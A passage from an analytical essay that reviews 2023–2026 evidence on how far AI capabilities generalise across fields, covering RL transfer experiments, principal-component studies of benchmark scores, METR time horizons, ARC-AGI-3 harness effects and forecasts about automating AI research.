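Mehta and colleagues compared how the model worked on SWE-Bench Pro before and after training. After training, it ran a formal test of its own code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It wrote an average of 112 new lines per problem instead of 416, and it looked up the same information less often. It also interpreted data more carefully on an office task. The original model had treated the formulas in a spreadsheet as missing numbers, while the trained one reopened the file to get the values. Checking one's work is useful in both fields, so learning to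 do it in one could plausibly improve results in the other, even though the tasks look quite different.

The fields were not entirely separate, however. The office tasks included work with terminals, which programmers use constantly. Before RL, the Qwen model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up habits that Kimi had acquired from programming. Mehta and colleagues did not test the effects of imitation and RL separately, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

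The result also comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary if Surge AI repeated the training. The choice of test problems alone is unlikely to explain the rise of 5.8 points, because the test has 731 problems.

Surge AI used RL alone to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming and terminal tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports gains on six benchmarks.

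| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

This is nearer transfer, because the training and the tests both involve coding, but the tests still differed from the training. SWE-Marathon requires building complete systems, which takes hours, and the training contained nothing on that scale. On two of the benchmarks, the model ran in a harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) that it hadn't trained with. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, so the company could not have designed the tasks to match them.

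Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so their results in the table are not independent. The largest rise was on SWE-Marathon, where the model completed five tasks instead of one.

The scoring used in training helps to explain the gains. A model got partial credit for each requirement it met, but on the programming tasks it got none if it broke anything that had worked before. The original Kimi had often come close to solving a task, and on DeepSWE its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests of the new feature. On the tasks that only the trained version solved, the original had tended to forget a requirement or check only the easy cases. Mehta and colleagues conclude that Kimi mainly learned to finish work it already knew how to do, which is similar to Cheng and colleagues' view of mathematics.

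Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that a small set of its tasks improves a model broadly. The scores may well be accurate, but an independent team should repeat both experiments before anyone relies on the size of the gains.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team tried to improve agents by training them to predict how a computer will respond to a command, rather than to act. If a program is going to run out of memory, for example, the model should predict the error message. This training, used as a warm-up, improved performance on seven agent benchmarks, including tests of terminal work, software engineering and web search.

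The gains on agent benchmarks are evidence that learning to predict the results of actions helps an agent choose them. This makes sense, since foreseeing what an action will do should lead to better choices. The gains are only weak evidence that practice in one environment helps in another, because the prediction training covered seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software projects and search engines.

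### Starting from a broad model

Most of these experiments used models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, though the two from Surge AI used much larger ones. The researchers retrained only open models, because outsiders can't freely retrain the best commercial systems. Small models may gain more than large ones from training in one field, because they have more basic faults to correct. Or they may gain less, if larger networks are better at using one procedure for many purposes. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

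The training was also short. Cheng and colleagues made their main comparisons after 200 steps of RL, and in each step the model attempted 512 problems 16 times each. When they continued to 350 steps, they could predict Qwen's later mathematics scores fairly well from the earlier ones, but their predictions for programming and planning were less reliable. Transfer after a short run may therefore not reliably predict transfer after the much longer runs that large developers can afford.

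The most important limitation for the car argument is that every model was already broad. Before Qwen was trained with RL on mathematics, it could write emails, answer science questions and produce working programs. Training in one field changed how well it did these things, sometimes for the better. A car is narrow when engineers start adding features, so a comparable experiment would begin with a network that had learned only algebra and couldn't read the questions on the healthcare exam.

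## Statistics across models: whether skills rise together

Outsiders can't retrain the best commercial models, but they can compare their scores. Public leaderboards list results for hundreds of models on tests of mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. If models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, improving one skill may improve the others.

### Models as test-takers

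AI researchers have borrowed the methods psychologists use to study general ability in people, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. In the first, every benchmark measures a separate ability, so a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on another. In the second, a single ability accounts for everything the scores have in common.

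Suppose five models take three tests and get these invented scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 60 |

Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has the same average and spread. They then find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, which is called the first principal component. Here the weights are 0.64 for mathematics, 0.56 for programming and 0.52 for law, so the component is close to a plain average. It accounts for 81% of the variation in the scores, compared with a third if the three tests were unrelated.

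Nearly all of the remaining 19% is a contrast between programming and law. Model C is 10 points better than model D at programming but 30 points worse at law. So models can have quite different strengths even when the first component is large.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation, *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*, where *K* is the number of tests. For 12 tests with a correlation of 0.79, this gives 81%. The share therefore mostly summarizes how strongly the tests correlate and doesn't explain why they do.

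### One large dimension

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) studied 591 models and 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the average correlation between those tests as 0.73, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor general achievement rather than general intelligence, since the scores might mainly reflect what the models had been taught.

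Later researchers found even larger shares. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models, and Zhu added tests of paid professional work. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for creative tasks, which might seem to need different talents from mathematics.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the largest dimension |
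|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

For comparison, Krakauer gives a typical range of 40–60% for people. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different tests and slightly different methods. Zhu and Haznitrama et al. took their scores from the same leaderboard, run by the company Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

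Researchers disagree about how many smaller dimensions accompany the large one. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three dimensions in 29 models and 27 tasks (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) and concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic". Zhu notes that another team found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and adds that the number depends as much on the rule for counting dimensions as on the data.

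### Tests of paid work

Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks measure something that ordinary tests miss. The study used four: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench, and two tests of conversational agents, one set in banking. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with numerical thresholds, before analysing the data. One failed, as did part of another.

Contrary to the hypothesis, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor once Zhu had allowed for the models' release dates. Models that did well on academic tests also tended to do well on the economic ones, and by the usual statistical rule, there was only one factor across all twelve benchmarks.

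The partial failure concerned Zhu's prediction that removing the effect of release date would lower the largest factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so missing the threshold by a tenth of a point means very little. The result also depended on how Zhu counted models. The 96 "models" include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings, and when Zhu counted each model only once, the drop was 24.1 points.

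Zhu also tried to predict each economic score from the other eleven tests. A model's plain average on those tests accounted for 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary accounted for 81%. This small advantage disappeared with another family of prediction methods. A company choosing a model for office work could therefore learn a lot from the average, though three of the eleven tests were always economic ones.

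### Two teams that never meet

As with people, correlated scores don't show that one skill improves another. Suppose one team works only on a company's contract-reading software and another only on its X-ray software, and the teams share no data, code or staff. If each team raises its program's score by about 10 points a year, the two scores will rise together even though neither program improves the other.

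| Year | Contracts score | X-ray score | Contracts, compared with trend | X-rays, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 29 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | 29 | 42 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | 38 | 50 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 49 | 58 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | 62 | 71 | +2 | +1 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.99, and the first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance, but neither program affects the other. The scores correlate because both improve every year. The last two columns show how far each score is above or below its own steady trend, and those columns have a correlation of exactly zero.

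Rating every car sold since 1980 on its brakes, fuel economy, crash protection and sound system would probably also reveal a large general factor, because newer cars tend to be better in all four respects. That factor would not mean that improving a car's sound system improves its brakes.

In Krakauer's data, release dates account for 47% to 72% of the variation in AI models' scores on each of five benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. This happens because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

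Size has a similar effect. Using data from 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions, Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for the number of weights. A bigger network can be better at both law and algebra even if skill in one doesn't help with the other.

Most developers also train on much of the same internet text. A developer who cleans that text more carefully may improve a model in every subject at once. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they work on all of them. Their separate efforts on mathematics, programming and science would show up as a single general factor, much as the two teams' efforts do.

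### Allowing for age and size

Real scores stay correlated after researchers remove the obvious trends, unlike the scores of the two imaginary teams. For 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, Krakauer subtracted from each score the value predicted from the model's release date. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Kearns removed the effect of size instead, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

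These corrections rule out the simplest version of the two-teams explanation, in which the passage of time alone explains why skills rise together. But models of the same age can still differ in size, because companies often release a large model and a cheaper, smaller one at the same time. Correcting for size can still leave differences in age, and newer models usually have better training.

The fairest comparison would be between models of the same age trained with the same amount of computing power. Zhu came closest, with 58 configurations whose training compute was known. Removing the effect of release date lowered the largest factor's share by 16.5 points, but removing the effects of both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap because later models are larger. With so few configurations, the difference may be noise.

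Even models perfectly matched on age and compute would still differ in data, staff and training methods. To learn about transfer, researchers would also need matched models whose developers had concentrated on different subjects. If a developer that put most of its effort into programming also produced a model with unusually good scores in law, transfer would be a plausible reason. Companies rarely publish how they divide their effort, so outsiders can seldom make this comparison.

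### Whether the general factor is shrinking

David Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that AI models have had a strong general factor but thinks it has begun to weaken. He divided models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period, using four benchmarks: general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
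|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In the last period, developers began to release reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension may be appearing, with reasoning models doing best on problems that need a long search and other models doing best on recall. He attributes the earlier part of the fall to companies adopting more varied designs and training their models for particular uses.

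The fall from 92% to 64% compares eight models with four, which is far too few to establish a trend. As a check, Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models so that the four benchmarks had no real connection. About one shuffle in 20 still gave a first component of 64% or more. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models, and Krakauer says he couldn't run the check on so few. The 64% is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

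His better evidence comes from five benchmarks, on which the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, with seven models in each. Because each period was short, the models' ages can't explain much of the difference. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach the top of a test, the gaps between their scores shrink, and luck and badly written questions account for more of the remaining gaps. Correlations can then weaken even if the underlying skills still rise together.

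Krakauer also argues that skills trade off against one another beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25 for five equally weighted tests, even if no skill interfered with another. Subtracting the average from five numbers leaves remainders that must add up to zero, so some have to be negative whenever others are positive.

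The individual correlations are more useful than their average. Scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated after the subtraction, as were scores in school mathematics and programming. This suggests that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures, though it doesn't show that training for one harms the other.

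Larger samples from 2026 don't fit a general collapse either. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% and Zhu found 79.4%, well after reasoning models had become common. Those samples mix models of many ages and sizes, so they can't rule out a modest weakening among the newest ones.

### What the first component leaves out

Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, then uses the two to predict the model's score on that benchmark. The method assumes that capability has a single dimension, so the index alone can't show that it does. But the predictions match the actual scores well, which would not happen if the benchmarks were unrelated.

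In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of a separate principal component analysis of the same data explains only about half the variance. This is well below the figures from other studies, probably in part because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include video, games and operating a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

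Skill at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, raises a model's score on the second component, while skill at video or very hard mathematics lowers it. A colleague of the author immediately recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was barely larger than one would expect from random numbers.

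Epoch uses this result to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, all tasks depend on one underlying ability, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything. The contingent world is like the example of the two teams, on a larger scale. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

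The second component slightly favours the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become equally outstanding at advanced mathematics. If improvement in one field carried over fully to others, a developer's priorities should have little effect on which fields its models do best in. They do have an effect, so transfer is incomplete, but the second component is too weak to show how incomplete it is.

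Epoch considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Companies would have less reason to buy separate practice tasks for law, finance and medicine if practice in one of these fields greatly improved performance in the others. But they might buy them even then, because direct practice could still be the quickest way to improve in a particular field. Epoch proposes testing models on something unusual that their training didn't cover, to see whether scores rise with general capability, although outsiders can't be sure what the training left out.

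### Gaps between fields

Correlations show whether the same models do well on different tests, but not whether models are equally capable in different fields. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares fields by the length of the tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

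METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's driving software.

| Field | Horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | at a similar rate |
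| Tesla's driving software | not directly comparable | doubled about every 20 months |

A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Poor mouse control may explain the gap, since badly aimed clicks accounted for 75% of the failures in one set of computer tasks. A model that can plan a task but can't reliably click the right button will fail at almost everything on a screen.

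A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in 20 months, while Tesla's only doubled in that time. Tesla's slow progress shows that progress in AI as a whole doesn't improve every application at the same rate. It isn't evidence about transfer within a language model, because Tesla's software is a separate system.

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slowing. But it warns that its estimates are noisy, and that researchers tend to build benchmarks for easily scored tasks that models may soon be able to do. The benchmarks mostly left out the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In a more recent guide to its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still calls AI capabilities "jagged" and expects time horizons for economically valuable work to range over several orders of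 magnitude.

### A profile with zeros in it

*A Definition of AGI* shows the unevenness more clearly by scoring models on ten abilities, each worth 10 points. A well-educated adult would score 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
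| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Five abilities account for 27 of the 30 points gained. Speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't improve, although mathematics went from 4 to full marks. Some of the gains may also come from abilities that developers added separately, rather than from progress in one skill carrying over to another. A model can't process speech until developers give it a way to take in sound, however good its algebra becomes.

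Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system could score 9 points for speed yet retain nothing new between sessions, and he doubts it would count as generally intelligent. A zero for storing memories is especially serious on Chollet's measure of intelligence, which depends on acquiring new skills. Developers partly work around this limitation by letting models read very long inputs or look up stored notes, which Reynolds regards as faking a lasting memory.

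*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more careful profile, based on testing people and AI systems on ten mental faculties. It would show where each system falls within the human range in each faculty, so a high score in one couldn't hide a low score in another. Its profiles are for hypothetical systems, so they don't update the scores for GPT-5.

Haznitrama and colleagues give more recent evidence from real models. They gave ten models text and picture versions of three adapted psychological tests. In one test, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on a picture version and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of the same boxes. Human participants did about equally well with text and pictures.

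Models' average scores across the three tests correlated strongly (0.86) with their averages on standard benchmarks. But for one test, which presented pattern puzzles as pictures, the correlation was only 0.09. Neither figure is precise, because each comes from ten models at most. Still, the low correlation suggests that standard benchmarks can fail to measure an ability that people use all the time. Zhu's main analysis, for instance, left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had a score for it. A general factor calculated from written tests may partly reflect what written tests have in common.

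## Forecasts: adding skills one by one, and automating AI research

A developer can raise a model's scores in many subjects by paying for separate work on each, even if little of what the model learns in one carries over to the others. The computer scientist Andrew Ng says developers now improve language models largely this way. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter in his newsletter, he accepts that training on the public web made these models far more general than programs that predict house prices or play Go. But he says progress became piecemeal once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web.

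To teach a model about a niche in healthcare, for example, researchers collect or generate a lot of text about it, remove duplicates and poor passages, and paraphrase the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they build simulated websites for it to practise on. Like Sutskever, Ng notes that people generalise better from far less reading and practice.

Ng still expects rapid progress, because piecemeal improvements add up and models do generalise to a limited degree. He also expects it to take many more years of hard work.

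### Skills that a good learner wouldn't need in advance

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same practice. AI companies buy simulated environments in which models practise using Excel or a browser, whereas people can start work without first rehearsing with every piece of software they might use. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

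Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and any job contains many small tasks like this, which change from day to day. Employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

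Patel considers the reply that it is more efficient to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

He also overlooks the possibility that companies are hedging. A company that expected to have a human-like learner in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel this year, and its forecast might be wrong. The spending is good evidence that models don't yet learn as people do, but weaker evidence about how soon they will.

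### Thousands of practice tasks

Six months before Patel's essay, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that practice environments could themselves produce a broad learner. They agree that RL currently gives models skills that generalise poorly, but blame the small number of environments. They expect RL across thousands of varied environments to do what broad pretraining did for GPT-3, which could often pick up a task from a few examples.

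Barnett and colleagues estimate that a reinforcement learning (RL) run as expensive as the pretraining of a leading model would require enough tasks to occupy a person for roughly 10,000 years. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. To get enough tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. A computer can check whether the two programs match.

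The comparison with GPT-3 has a weakness, because replication training covers only software, while GPT-3's training text covered subjects as varied as law, cookery and gossip. Barnett and colleagues partly concede this. They doubt that replication training would automate all work, and suspect the resulting models would still be poor at management and planning in other fields. They see it as a step towards some later method. Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments, so it would benefit if developers took their advice.

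Marcus (2025) had raised a more general objection in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He noted that developers were demonstrating reasoning models mainly on mathematics and coding, where they can generate huge amounts of verified data, and he thought the method was unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world. Willison (2025), however, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that models trained on such tasks spontaneously learn to break problems into intermediate steps, which could be useful in many fields.

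Skills learned through RL sometimes transfer. In *Corecraft*, for instance, training on simulated customer support also raised a model's scores on other tests of tool use. But a gain from one environment doesn't show whether the gains grow as developers add more environments, which is where Barnett and colleagues disagree with Ng.

Barnett and colleagues also disagree with Patel about how much the spending would likely improve models. Patel cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that an improvement like the one between successive GPT models would take a millionfold increase in RL computing. Barnett and colleagues envisage a thousandfold increase over DeepSeek-R1. If performance rises by the same amount each time computing grows tenfold, a thousandfold increase would bring only half that improvement. Their proposal therefore depends on variety producing gains that more computing alone would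 not.

Even a successful new method might not speed up progress. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that AI has kept up its pace only because researchers always had another promising idea to pursue. It counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that greatly exceeded the trend.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

Developers can also add parts to the harness, the software around a model, without changing the model. ARC-AGI-3, the latest puzzle test Chollet helped create, shows how much this can matter.

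The test consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper about the test, a model scores 100% on a level if it finishes in as many moves as a typical successful human player. If it needs more, its score is the square of the ratio of human moves to its own, so taking twice as many moves earns 25% and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more.

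When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
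| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticised the harness in July for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so that the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's own settings keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. They raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones used for the official scores.

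According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that it used standard settings so that comparisons between models would be fair. The 62.7% is useful mainly for such comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, because both scores came from the same harness and the rise therefore reflects a change in the model.

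The 99.9% figure is a better guide to how Astra compares with people, because people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. The settings contain no rules or strategies for the games, and developers can use them for other work, so they aren't specific to this test.

A memory that helps in every game is closer to a threshold than to a parking camera, since this one addition made a whole class of games playable. But it did so only for a model that could use it well. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below 40% on easier games.

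A harness designed around particular games is much more like a parking camera, in that it can help with one task and not another. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on others. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation leaves these harnesses out of its official scores because it believes the results would reflect the designers' intelligence as well as the model's.

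Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested whether a small change to a harness could help with several kinds of task. He used the same agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes and a test of command-line work, and added an instruction to stop and report when it had difficulty. A simple program then told it to continue. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, rose in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, and changed slightly in both directions on command-line work. The agent also used more computing power, which may account for some of the gain.

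An agent built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better. When Rodionov had the harness restart a game automatically whenever the agent lost, 34% to 60% of the gap closed. The agent already had the information it needed to restart games properly but hadn't used that information reliably. More experience doesn't always help, even when it is closely related to the task. In the mazes, seven practice levels lowered the scores of agents that used GPT-5.5, while one newer model benefited from them at one setting and got mixed results at another.

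Useful additions may also become part of later models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first got from GPT-3 by changing its prompts and OpenAI later trained into o1. Models can also make additions themselves. When the foundation let Astra write and run code, the model built a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. Each program was narrow, but unlike a car, which can't design its own parking camera, Astra wrote each one itself when the game required it.

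### What a perfect score leaves out

By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't include the harness used for these scores. Other models had made much less progress. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles, but only 5.81% on the games, so skill at one kind of abstract puzzle doesn't guarantee skill at another.

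The foundation doesn't claim Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also warns in its paper that a developer could train a model on millions of similar puzzles, so that a test meant to measure adaptation would partly measure practice. The foundation believes this had already happened with the two earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. Outsiders can't rule out that it has happened with the games too.

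If Astra had become a much better learner in general, its other scores should have risen too. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of varied tests run by Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Astra made up fewer facts and did better at long office tasks, but it got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the tie may partly reflect the limits of the old tests. Even so, Astra's overall score changed surprisingly little compared with the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%.

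Robots provide a harder test. Patel argued that robotics is mainly a problem of learning, since people can quickly learn to do useful work by remotely controlling existing robots. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 experiment in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice runs per task. All nine got full marks for walking around a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra also played a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of only five dishes in the rack.

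Better software around the model might fix some of this. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts with the old controls and in all ten with new ones. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The model was the same in both cases, so poor results with a robot can come from awkward controls as well as from slow learning.

### One chance in a thousand

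In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. The post's argument relies partly on claims about what AI systems could not do in November 2025, and events in 2026 provide an early test of several of those claims.

The clearest failure is Bouchard's claim that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, which one genuine example is enough to refute. Bouchard also doubted that a millionfold increase in training would produce such an idea. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about covering every link in a network exactly twice with loops. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new result in quantum physics that the physicist Steve Hsu published in late 2025 with the help of an AI system.

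People learned StarCraft II far faster than AlphaStar did, and Bouchard also meant this finding to apply to AI more widely. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the typical successful player. But Bouchard counted all of AlphaStar's practice, while the ARC figure excludes everything Astra learned before the game began. The new result shows that a heavily trained model can adapt quickly to a small, unfamiliar game, but not that training has become as efficient as human learning.

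The claim that AI can't learn from video as well as it learns from text is harder to judge. Tesla's driving network learned from video, though only for one broad task. The trouble with laundry suggests that models still understand physical objects much less well than they understand text. Bouchard also expected AI companies' valuations to crash, but gave no date.

These results should raise Bouchard's estimate, though not necessarily by much. As an illustration, if they were ten times as likely given AGI by 2032 as without it, they would raise the probability from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. A better reason to doubt the original figure is that it left so little room for surprises, and at least one came within a year.

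### Using a narrow researcher to build a general system

Some people who expect AGI soon accept that models generalise poorly, but think that a system good at little besides AI research could solve the problem. This is indirect construction, and the argument has several steps:

1. Computers can check programs and many experimental results automatically, so developers can train models to be very good at this work.
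2. With enough of this training, a model can do most of what an AI researcher does.
3. Developers can run many thousands of copies, which test ideas much faster than people could.
4. The copies discover a way for machines to learn as efficiently as people.
5. Developers use this method to train a new system, which becomes general.

The first system never has to learn law or cookery, so the car argument doesn't apply to it.

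Patel finds the fourth step very implausible. People have been trying to build a general learner for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would succeed. He compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He also thinks the companies' efforts to make models good at PowerPoint slides count against it, because a model doesn't need that skill to automate AI research.

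An inventor doesn't always need the ability being invented. The engineers who built AlphaZero, for example, couldn't beat it at chess. Bouchard makes a stronger version of Patel's objection, which is that research itself requires efficient learning. He calls research one of the most changeable occupations. A good researcher learns a lot from a few expensive experiments and then changes direction.

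Many copies of an automated researcher could make up for slow learning if experiments were as quick as AlphaGo Zero's practice games and needed as little compute. But training a large language model takes weeks or months, so even a million automated researchers would have to share a limited number of large experiments. They could run small ones much faster, but results from small models don't always hold for larger ones.

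*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) offers some early evidence about the second step. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the view that models learn the checkable parts of research first. The indirect route doesn't require programming skill to transfer to law, but it still requires that skill to transfer to choosing good questions and recognising a sound answer.

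In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they need independent checking. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the original time, and the pace would rise by about 35%. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to spend time checking what Claude does.

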